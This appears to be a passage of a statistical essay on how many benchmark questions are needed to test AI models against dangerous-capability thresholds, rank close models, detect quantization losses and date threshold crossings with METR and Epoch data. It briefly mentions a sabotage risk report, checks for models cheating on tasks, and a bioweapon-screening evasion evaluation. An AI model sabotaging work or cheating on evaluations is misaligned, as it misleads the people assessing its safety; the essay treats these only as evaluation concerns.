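| Mythos 5.1 | Evading DNA-order screening | 10 pathogens | all 10 | 1 | Yes |

The virology question set is an easy case because a true score of 58% is so far above 22.1% that 20 questions would very probably have been enough to show the difference.

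Anthropic reported both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as below the 50% threshold on the 45 software repair tasks. If the variance splits between and within tasks as in the ten-question example at the start, ten runs per task give a standard error of about 6.7 points, or 3 tasks, for such repairs in general. Opus 4.6 fell short by 1.26 tasks, less than half a standard error, and the interval for its general success rate runs from about 34% to 60%. Replacing two tasks that it always fails with two that it always solves would have put it above the threshold. For these exact 45 tasks, the same assumption gives a standard error of about 1 point, so Opus 4.6 is probably below 50% on them, but Sonnet 4.6 could be on either side.

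Anthropic said it wanted to learn whether a model can reliably do this sort of engineering work, which is a question about such tasks in general. If Opus 4.6 had been presumed capable until shown otherwise, it would have had to average about 16 or fewer of the 45 tasks to be judged below the threshold. If its true score is 47.2%, showing that it is below 50% would take more than 2,000 tasks, even with ten runs of each. The verdict made little practical difference because Anthropic had already put in place the security measures that crossing this threshold would require.

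Anthropic was more cautious about the influenza task. It described Opus 4.6's score of 0.79 as at the 0.80 threshold, and counted that threshold as crossed or met. On its automated weapons tests, it also reports the highest score from several versions of a model, which makes errors more likely to be false alarms. A score one point above or below a cut-off means little. When Anthropic updated the software for the virology question set, the scores of two older models changed by 3 and 4 points, in opposite directions.

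When a model scores above the cut-off of a rule-out test, the decision has to rest on other evidence, as happened with Anthropic's AI research suite. Anthropic had set the cut-off of 0.60 conservatively, so that any score below it would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored just above it, as its predecessor had, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement within three months. By the zero-failure calculation, no yes answers out of 16 puts the share of similar staff who would say yes below 17%. At first, however, five of the 16 had said that replacement was likely or already possible, which is consistent with a share anywhere from 14% to 56%. Anthropic followed up with those five, and all of them either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more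 pessimistic. Anthropic had reason to follow up, since some of their answers contradicted one another, but questioning only the yes answers can only move the result towards "not crossed". Anthropic acknowledged that a clean rule-out was difficult and published a separate report on the risk of sabotage.

The Mythos 5.1 card applies both presumptions to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to say whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, so it treated the model as able to. For novel weapons, where the question is whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold but still restricted access to some biology capabilities. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with that conclusion but criticises it for relying on perhaps fewer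 than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. No expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist, but if three randomly chosen chemists all say no, up to 63% of chemists could still say yes.

Developers can also change a threshold between evaluations. In a trial of whether Opus 4.6 helped biologists write a virus protocol, Anthropic counted critical mistakes, so fewer mistakes meant a more capable model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 out of 18 as an important warning, but it lowered the figure to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect this result, but it makes a future warning less likely. Gekker and colleagues want experts to debate thresholds while designing the test and settle them before any results come in. The commentator Zvi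 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), would let developers relax a rule on good evidence, but wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count.

### When a small expert-built set is enough

Cost is the usual reason for keeping these tests small. Kwa describes both writing tasks and timing humans on them as very expensive, and says METR deliberately put quality before quantity. Running the suite also takes work. METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in total, and needs at least one to two weeks to fix breakdowns and check for cheating. But a high cost per task doesn't make a 45-task result more precise, so it justifies a small set only when the model is likely to be far from the threshold, as on the virology questions.

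Realism is a better argument for using few tasks. Thirty realistic break-ins are better evidence of whether a model can break into a company than ten thousand quiz questions about network security, and adding more quiz questions wouldn't change that. But 30 realistic tasks still sample only a few of the ways an attack can succeed or fail, and two long virology tasks sample even fewer. Experts can improve coverage by deliberately choosing different kinds of task, but this doesn't fully make up for having so few.

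A small set also works well when the threshold is whether the model can do something at all, because one verified success shows that it can. Failures are much weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that in cybersecurity testing the models could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. Such a result rules out more when it is based on more independent attempts. Twenty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of 14%, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

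Developers can make a small test safer by setting the alarm below the capability level they consider dangerous. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. If the danger level is a 50% success rate, an alarm set at 10 solved tasks out of 30 catches a model at that level about 98% of the time. Setting the alarm lower in this way is equivalent to presuming that the model is above the threshold unless the results show otherwise.

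The drawback of this alarm is that it also flags harmless models. It goes off 41% of the time for a model with a true score of 30%, and 6% of the time for one at 20%. With 200 tasks, the alarm can be set at 86 solved tasks, or 43%, and still catch a model at the danger level about 98% of the time, while a model at 30% would almost never trigger it. Under a cautious presumption, extra tasks mainly spare harmless models from unnecessary restrictions. A small set is therefore defensible as long as the developer accepts its false alarms and doesn't explain them away.

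False alarms are easier to accept if the first response is mild. On Anthropic's virology tasks, a score between 50% and 80% leads to further evaluation. The essay on warning levels proposes a series of such triggers based on things a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much they have to correct it. An evaluator can then use a small question set to decide when a large one is needed. Anthropic has since gone further with its threshold for AI research. According to FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027*, the company stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress and overall acceleration, although its current models had not been measured above it.

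## How many questions tell two similar models apart, and why thresholds need fewer

A second model's score has its own error, unlike a fixed threshold. How much that error increases the number of questions needed depends on whether both models answered the same questions.

### Separate question sets

Suppose one laboratory tests model A on 1,000 questions and another tests model B on 1,000 different questions of the same kind. Either model may have drawn the easier set. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

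SE = √( [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / n ),

where pA and pB are the models' true scores and n is the number of questions each one answers. Near 50%, the part in square brackets is 0.5, twice the 0.25 of a threshold test, so each model has to answer twice as many questions. Detecting a 2-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 questions per model and 19,600 in total.

Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives 9,806 questions for telling a score of 50% from 52% and 1,506 for telling 95% from 97%. For scores near 50%, it puts the smallest reliably detectable gap at 8.8 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 33 points on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. Sabr Research treats any smaller lead as noise, but that is too strict, because a measured lead of 6.2 points is statistically significant with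 500 questions per model.

### The same questions for both models

Two models usually answer the same questions, and the formula above then overstates the uncertainty. If the set happens to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly moves. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working question by question. The evaluator records 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 if they had the same result. The average of these numbers is the gap between the two scores, and their variance is

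Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right, and it comes off the total twice.

Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, both models solve 385, neither solves 365, only A solves 135 and only B solves 115. A then scores 52% and B scores 50%. For pass-or-fail questions, the variance of the differences is the share of questions on which the models disagree, minus the square of the gap. Here that is 0.25 − 0.0004, so the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 points if the models had answered separate sets of questions. A's lead is 1.3 standard errors, and it would have to exceed 3.1 points to be significant.

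The 750 questions on which the models agree don't show which is better, so McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 250 disagreements. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. A paired comparison is therefore a threshold test with the threshold at 50%, in which each disagreement counts as one question. A won 135 of the 250 disagreements, or 54%. By the formula for thresholds, distinguishing 54% from 50% takes about 1,230 disagreements, or about 4,900 questions if the models disagree on one in four.

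A given gap takes fewer questions to detect when the two models agree more often. If they disagreed on only 5% of questions, the same 2-point gap would mean that A won 70% of the disagreements. Detecting that would take 49 disagreements, or about 980 questions.

The table expresses agreement as a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The table assumes both models score close to 50%.

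| Correlation between the models' results | Questions on which they disagree | Questions needed for a 2-point gap | Smallest gap that 500 questions reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9,811 | 8.9 points |
| 0.3 | 35% | 6,868 | 7.4 points |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4,906 | 6.3 points |
| 0.7 | 15% | 2,943 | 4.9 points |
| 0.9 | 5% | 981 | 2.8 points |

If two models' scores on the same questions are uncorrelated, pairing them takes as many questions as using separate sets. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so detecting a 2-point gap between two such models would take roughly 3,000 to 7,000 questions.

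### Miller's formula and an error in its example

Pairing cancels only the differences in difficulty that both models share. It does nothing about run-to-run chance, since a lucky run by A on some question has no bearing on how B does there. The sample-size formula in Miller's paper keeps the two sources apart. For one run per question by each model, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σA² + σB²) / gap².

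The terms σA² and σB² are the two models' within-question variances. The term ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. If A's chance is higher than B's by the same amount on every question, ω² is zero, however much the questions differ in difficulty. An evaluator can estimate all three terms from earlier results in which models attempted each question several times.

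The formula is correct, but the worked example contains a mistake. Miller supposes that each question's score is the model's exact probability of giving the right answer, which removes run-to-run chance, so σA² and σB² are zero. The scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each model a variance of 1/12, and their correlation is 0.5, which gives a covariance of 1/24. It follows that

ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12.

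The paper gives 1/9, which would be right for a correlation of one third. With that value, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, but the paper's stated assumptions give about 727. The paper uses 1/9 again in a later example with a 198-question benchmark, so it reports the smallest detectable gap with one run each as 13.2 points instead of 12.9. In February 2026, the paper's public record listed only Miller's original version of November 2024, with no correction.

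Miller concludes from the 969 that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The corrected figure is below 1,000, but it leaves out run-to-run chance, which has to be included for most benchmarks because they mark each answer as right or wrong. If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each model's within-question variance is 1/6, which raises the total from 1/12 to 5/12. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 3,600 questions, so the assumption about marking changes the result far more than the arithmetic slip does.

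### How large the paired variance usually is

An evaluator who is planning a comparison needs a value for the paired variance before seeing any results. Wang measured it for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that it usually comes close to a simple value:

Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p),

where p is the accuracy of either model. This is the variance of one model's score on its own. The standard error that a results table gives for a single model can therefore also serve, roughly, as the standard error of the gap between that model and a close rival. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, a model at 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. A lead over another model has to reach about 8 points to be significant in a paired comparison, against 11 points in an unpaired one. Averaging over repeated runs can lower this further.

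Wang explains the rule with a model of question difficulty. Suppose two models have equal chances of success on each question. These chances vary across questions in a U-shaped curve, with many close to 0 or 1 and fewer in between. Wang uses a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, for which exactly half of a single model's variance lies between questions and half lies within them. Pairing cancels the between-question half for both models, leaving the two within-question halves, which add up to p(1 − p). This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, the middle of Anthropic's range.

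In real models, variance does not always split evenly into between-question and run-to-run parts. On CRUXEval at low temperature, the between-question part was larger. Wang found that the rule still held there, except for models that reasoned step by step before answering. The rule probably held because the questions that are hard for one model are not exactly the ones that are hard for another, so pairing leaves some between-question variance, which makes up for the smaller run-to-run variance. The rule has stronger support from observation than from theory.

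The p(1 − p) approximation also has known exceptions. When models do little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, their results are nearly independent and the paired variance is closer to 2p(1 − p). The variance is far below p(1 − p) when one system is derived from another. Wang found two such outliers among the SWE-bench Verified entries, where one system applied a fixed filter to existing answers instead of generating new ones.

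*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) provides an independent check. It calculates how many questions are needed, with and without pairing, for 40 comparisons between five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Pairing reduced the number by a median factor of 2.15, and by between 1.6 and 2.75 for the middle half of the comparisons. Wang's rule predicts a factor of 2. The paper presents this reduction as an improvement on Miller's formula, which it wrongly calls unpaired, since ω² already includes the covariance. The measured saving over a truly unpaired calculation is still sound.

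### The gap makes the difference

With Wang's rule, the number of questions for a paired comparison is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / gap²,

which is the same as the formula for a threshold. The second model brings an error of its own, but pairing typically removes about as much variance as the second model adds. At the same gap, ranking two models takes about as many questions as testing one model against a fixed level.

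| True gap, near 50% | One model against a threshold, or two models on the same questions | Two models on separate questions, per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 | 98 |
| 10 points | 196 | 392 |
| 5 points | 785 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 4,906 | 9,811 |
| 1 point | 19,622 | 39,245 |

Detecting a threshold takes fewer questions in practice because the gaps are usually larger. Shrinking the gap from 20 points to 2 multiplies the number of questions needed by 100, while switching from shared to separate questions only doubles it.

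In a 2026 snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, two systems tied for first place at 79.2% (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026, *SOTA or Luck?*). About two dozen tasks would be enough to show that a system with that true score is above 50%. During 2025, the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Reliably detecting a gap of that size between two systems near 79% would take about 20,000 tasks, 40 times as many as the benchmark has. With its 500 tasks, the smallest reliably detectable gap at that level is about 5 points.

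Threshold tests tend to need fewer questions than rankings because evaluators choose the threshold and the smallest excess over it that matters. In a ranking, the gap is whatever separates the models, and people care most about ranking models that are close. But a threshold test can need just as many questions when the gap is equally small. Detecting a gap of 2.8 points, like the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and its cut-off on software repairs, takes about 2,500 questions with one run each, whether the gap is to a cut-off or to another model.

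Developers of agent benchmarks sometimes defend small question sets by arguing that no model can solve the tasks by guessing. Wang accepts this argument for a first success, such as solving an important open problem, which shows that a model has crossed a threshold. But once several models solve some of the tasks, ranking them by how many they solve requires the usual number of questions, however hard the tasks are.

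### Choices that change the count by a factor of two or so

A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer questions than a two-sided one, as it does for a threshold. It suits a developer who only wants to know whether a cheaper version of a model is worse, but a leaderboard reader who wants to know which of two models is ahead needs a two-sided test.

Poor reporting is more expensive. Readers who have only two published scores cannot see how often the models disagreed, and have to assume independence or guess the correlation. Miller therefore recommends publishing the correlation, which lets anyone compute the paired standard error as

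√( SEA² + SEB² − 2 × SEA × SEB × correlation ).

Many readers instead check whether the two models' 95% intervals overlap. The intervals are separate only if the lead exceeds about 3.9 standard errors of a single score, while under Wang's rule a lead of 1.96 standard errors is significant. The overlap check therefore requires twice the lead with the same number of questions, or four times as many questions to detect the same lead.

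Planners can also choose too few questions. Kotawala describes a shortcut for comparing two models with true scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The planner takes 736 questions from a formula and multiplies by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing, which gives 515. The correct answer is 1,028. Kotawala attributes the 736 to a standard textbook formula and two common calculators, but it is the number for comparing one model with a fixed value. Comparing two models on separate samples takes 1,471 questions each, and the planner should have multiplied this number by 0.7. The shortcut omits the second model's variance but still applies a reduction that assumes it was included. A benchmark planned this way has a power of only 51% instead of 80%. Kotawala does not claim to know how often this mistake occurs in published evaluations.

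The correct formula worked well on real data. Kotawala took three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, drew 1,000 random sets of questions for each pair at the size the formula gave, and found a significant difference in 80% to 83% of the sets.

### Many models on one leaderboard

A table of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, an evaluator who tested every pair at the 5% level would report about two false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 45 tests, each pair is tested at the 0.11% level, so 3.26 replaces 1.96 in the formula and the number of questions rises by a factor of 2.14. A 2-point gap near 50% then takes about 10,500 questions to detect instead of 4,900.

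The correction grows slowly with the number of comparisons. With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs, but the correction multiplies the number of questions by only about 3.5. It also applies when an evaluator tests many models against a threshold, though there are fewer tests to correct for. Testing ten models against one threshold takes ten tests, which multiplies the number of questions by 1.7. Someone choosing between two models named in advance makes a single comparison and needs no correction.

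The highest score in a table is also likely to be inflated by luck. To estimate this effect on SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks from the benchmark's 500 and ranked all 173 systems again on each. They compared the winner's score in each sample with that system's score on all 500 tasks, then scaled the difference to the full size of the benchmark. By this estimate, the leaders' 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 record-breaking gains in 2025 were smaller than that.

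The two leaders came first in only 31% and 29% of the samples, and the third-placed system came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues place 13 systems in the top tier. That number is approximate because close systems change places more often in samples of 268 tasks than they would in fresh sets of 500, while the tiers are based on 80% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. In a separate check, they ranked systems on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Their correction for luck reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7 across 14 benchmarks.

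The number of reliable rankings on a leaderboard depends mostly on the gaps between the models' scores. Kotawala calls a pair of models resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of the measured size with 80% power. Of the 40 comparisons among small open-weight models, 11 were unresolved.

| Measured gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
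| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

The same analysis of the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions, could not distinguish four of the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other. That number rises to six if questions on the same subject are treated as related.

A pair of models counts as resolved only if the measured gap reaches 2.8 standard errors, while significance requires only 1.96. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs has a gap of 0.86 points, which McNemar's test finds significant because two equal models would differ this much less than 1% of the time. The gap is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests, so counting four of nine pairs as unresolved is fair for the table as a whole but slightly harsh for that pair. The required number of questions is also unstable when the measured gap is close to zero. For two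 models that differed by one question out of 1,267, it came to 2.4 million, which means only that the benchmark cannot separate them.

In the MMLU-Pro results, Wang's rule works for one pair of models but greatly overestimates the number of questions needed for a more correlated pair. The fifth and sixth models came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.45. Detecting their 1.88-point gap would take 5,787 questions, and Wang's rule gives about 5,200. The top two models were successive versions from one family, with a correlation of 0.92. Their gap was smaller, at 1.18 points, but detecting it would take only 1,697 questions, while Wang's rule gives about 11,000.

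Even a clearly detected difference may be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, give each model a range of possible ranks by counting how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. They applied this to 15 models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and asking each question in 100 wordings. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as separate observations, each model had its own rank, although the scores in the middle of the table were very close. Those ranks were certain only for those exact questions and wordings. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, some of the ranges overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth.

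To discount differences that are real but trivial, Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin, such as 2 points, and testing whether one model leads by more than that. The margin serves the same purpose as the indifference zone in school testing, but it requires more questions. If the true gap is 5 points, showing that it exceeds 2 means detecting the remaining 3, which takes about 2.8 times as many questions as showing that the gap is not zero.

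### Detecting damage to a single model

Developers often alter a model to make it cheaper to run, for instance by quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. They then need to know whether the change made it worse. The expected drop in score is often below one point, which would be too small to detect between unrelated models on most benchmarks. But the original and altered versions give the same result on nearly every question, so a paired comparison can detect unusually small differences.

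Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, tested altered versions of several models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They used a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether more than half of the changed results went from right to wrong. For the larger Llama model they used only 20,282 questions, because they dropped a mathematics benchmark on which even the unaltered model scored close to zero. The table gives some of their results for the pooled questions.

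| Version compared with the original | Results that changed | Measured loss | Chance of so large a loss if nothing is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same setup run again | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different chips | 2.7% | −0.14 points | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit version | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.002% |
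| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 2.5% |

Some results changed even when the model had not, because rounding errors in the hardware can alter an answer. The test correctly flagged none of these cases. It also distinguished two versions of the 8B model that had about the same number of changed results. Losses and gains balanced in one version, but about 54% of the changes in the other were losses, which is very unlikely to be chance with nearly 2,300 changes. A rule of thumb based only on the number of changed answers would have treated the two versions alike.

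The evidence for the 0.79-point loss is strong, but Kübler and colleagues are too confident about the 0.29-point loss in the larger model. They combine the benchmarks in three ways and flag a loss if any of the three tests is significant at 5%, so the false positive rate can be as high as 15%. For the 0.29-point loss, the tests gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, all above the 1.7% limit that a Bonferroni correction would set. With 20,282 questions and 4.2% of results changing, a single one-sided test needs a true loss of at least about 0.36 points to have 80% power. It would detect a true loss of 0.29 points about two times in three.

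The number of questions needed to detect a loss from altering a model depends on the size of the loss and on how many results change. If 9% of results change, detecting a 1-point loss with a one-sided test takes about 5,600 questions. For two unrelated models that score near 50%, the same test takes about 15,500. A developer can estimate the share of changed results from a small trial before deciding how many questions to run.

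Even fewer questions are needed if a change can only help. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) considers testing AI agents on 60 tasks with and without software meant to make them more reliable. If the software never turns a success into a failure, every disagreement between the two runs favours it, but McNemar's test still needs six disagreements for a significant result, because five in the same direction could too easily occur by chance. On 60 tasks, a measured improvement of less than 10 points therefore cannot be significant. If the software truly improved 5% of tasks, the 60-task test would detect it only 8% of the time, and 157 tasks would be needed for 80% power. That is far fewer than the 785 questions needed for a 5-point gap between two ordinary models near 50%, but the reduction disappears if the software also causes some failures.

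Because questions with unchanged results do not affect McNemar's test, a developer who tests many versions of one model can leave out questions whose results are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers. Leaving out the questions it always solved or always failed reduced the benchmark from 12,032 questions to 6,807. The smaller set kept 89% of the changed results for one altered version and 86% for another, so the test had nearly the same power with little more than half the questions. The score on the smaller set does not estimate accuracy on the whole benchmark, so a developer who also wants to test the model against a threshold still needs the full set.

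## How precisely a benchmark can date a threshold crossing

A benchmark too small to rank this month's leading models can still show roughly when models passed a given level, because models released a year apart usually differ far more than those released a week apart. How precise the date is depends on both the number of questions and how fast scores are rising.

### From an error in the score to an error in the date

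Suppose the capability of the best models rises steadily, so that at time t it equals a + r × t, where r is the rate of progress. It reaches a threshold c at time (c − a)/r. If the benchmark overstates capability by an amount e, the measured line is a + e + r × t, which reaches the threshold too soon by e/r. Hence

error in the date ≈ error in the measured capability / rate of progress.

When progress is uneven, the relevant rate is the rate of progress near the crossing. The units don't matter, because rescaling the scores multiplies the error and the rate by the same factor.

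For a model scoring near 50% on n questions, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.25/n) on each side of the score. To find how many questions are needed, the evaluator chooses the largest acceptable error in the crossing date, sets this margin equal to the score that models gain in that amount of time, and solves for n.

| Score gained per month | Questions to date a crossing within 1 month | Within 3 months |
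|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,604 | 1,067 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 267 |
| 6 points | 267 | 30 |

These numbers account only for the width of the interval and leave out the extra 0.84 standard errors needed for 80% power. If scores rise three times as fast, a ninth as many questions will date the crossing equally precisely, so a coarser benchmark is enough when progress is fast.

Public models arrive in separate releases, so the date of a threshold crossing is usually a release date, and an error in the score can lead the evaluator to pick the wrong model. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about one every seven or eight weeks. At that rate, with an error of 20 days, the evaluator will usually pick the right release or the one next to it.

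### Dating with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI fixes the scale of the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, including the earlier ones, the record had risen by 6 points a year.

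The sensor essay gives an error of 0.75 ECI points for a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and 4 points for a score of 95%. If capability rises by 14 ECI points a year, these errors correspond to about 20 days and 3.5 months. At 6 points a year, they correspond to 1.5 months and 8 months. The essay derives the errors from the typical scatter of scores, so they are closer to one standard error than to a 95% interval.

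The difference between the two scores comes from the S-shaped curve that links capability to score. One more point of capability raises the score by k × s(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction and k is the steepness of the curve. That increase is 0.25k at 50%, which is 5.3 times the 0.0475k at 95%. The essay's capability estimates of 161.6 for a model at 50% and 176 for one at 95% imply that k is about 0.2. FrontierMath scores would then rise about 6 points a month when the best models are near 50%, but only about 1 point a month near 95%.

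Assuming the noise is equal at every score, the error in the date of a crossing is 5.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%. If the noise came only from the choice of questions, scores near 95% would vary less, and the error would be 2.3 times as large. Dating a crossing at 95% as precisely as one at 50% would then still take 5.3 times as many questions.

Going by Epoch's published 90% intervals, the first model to pass a threshold of 145 very probably came out on either 31 March or 16 April 2025. Every model released before 31 March has an interval wholly below 145. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that day, has an interval from 142.6 to 147.3, so it may or may not have passed. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, has an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, wholly above the threshold.

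A threshold of 160 is much harder to date. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, is the first model whose interval reaches it. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, is the first with a central estimate above it, and Epoch's trend line crosses 160 in the same week. But in the data Epoch used, from 1 September 2026, no model's interval is entirely above 160. Claude Fable 5 has the highest estimate, at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is twice as wide as o3's, probably because few benchmarks are still hard enough for the newest models. April 2026 is the best guess for the crossing, but the data don't rule out a later date.

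The rate of progress is uncertain, but this hardly affects the estimated date of a past crossing. Epoch AI earlier estimated the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a 4-point error is equivalent to 3.2 months, compared with 3.4 months at 14 points a year.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon project is the best-known attempt to track AI progress on a scale that people can interpret directly. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks from HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA, a new set of very short software tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

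To find out how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each model on the tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

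log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The constants α and β describe how capable the model is and how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the task length at which log₂(t) = α/β. METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates on a scale where each doubling is an equal step.

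An error in a horizon is a factor, so it has to be converted into doublings before it can be turned into time:

error in the date ≈ log₂(error factor) × doubling time.

METR originally found that AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that the error bars on these horizons had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A factor of two is one doubling, so at the original pace the date of a threshold crossing is uncertain by about seven months either way.

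The newest models' horizons were harder to estimate. METR initially estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. Tasks that a model nearly always solves give little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the interval's upper limit depended largely on those 14.

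In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, including 31 that took eight hours or more. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR also found a shorter doubling time, 131 days, for models since 2023, which the last column of this table uses.

| Model and task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Width in months of progress |
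|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 228 tasks | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.4 | 6 |
| Opus 4.5, 170 tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 | 15 |
| Opus 4.5, 228 tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.1 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6, 228 tasks | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 3.6 | 16 |

By the usual square-root rule, going from 14 long tasks to 31 should make the interval about 1.5 times narrower. Measured in doublings, it became 1.7 times narrower, which is close given that METR changed other tasks too. Dating a model like Opus 4.5 to within a month either way would take about 20 times as many tasks, including more than 600 long ones. METR has since corrected an error in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), or about six weeks of progress. In October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that Opus 4.5's horizon in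 METR's data file was about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4.

The improvement did not last for newer models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports the figures for Opus 4.6 in the table and advises against taking the 12 hours literally. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model with a horizon that long solves most of the tasks, which leaves few failures for locating the 50% point. The lengths of the hardest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

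A nearly saturated suite can still show when models crossed lower thresholds. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so models had very probably passed a four-hour horizon by its release in February 2026. The interval for o3, released in April 2025, ends below four hours. The two intervals place the crossing within a period of about ten months, even though the horizon of Opus 4.6 is uncertain by a factor of 12.

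METR published a new version in November 2026. The title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace, a factor-of-two error in the horizon shifts the estimated crossing date by 3.6 months, about half the shift under the original trend.

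On some of the open-ended tasks, no tested model has crossed the threshold yet. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Such a result shows only that the crossing comes after the models tested.

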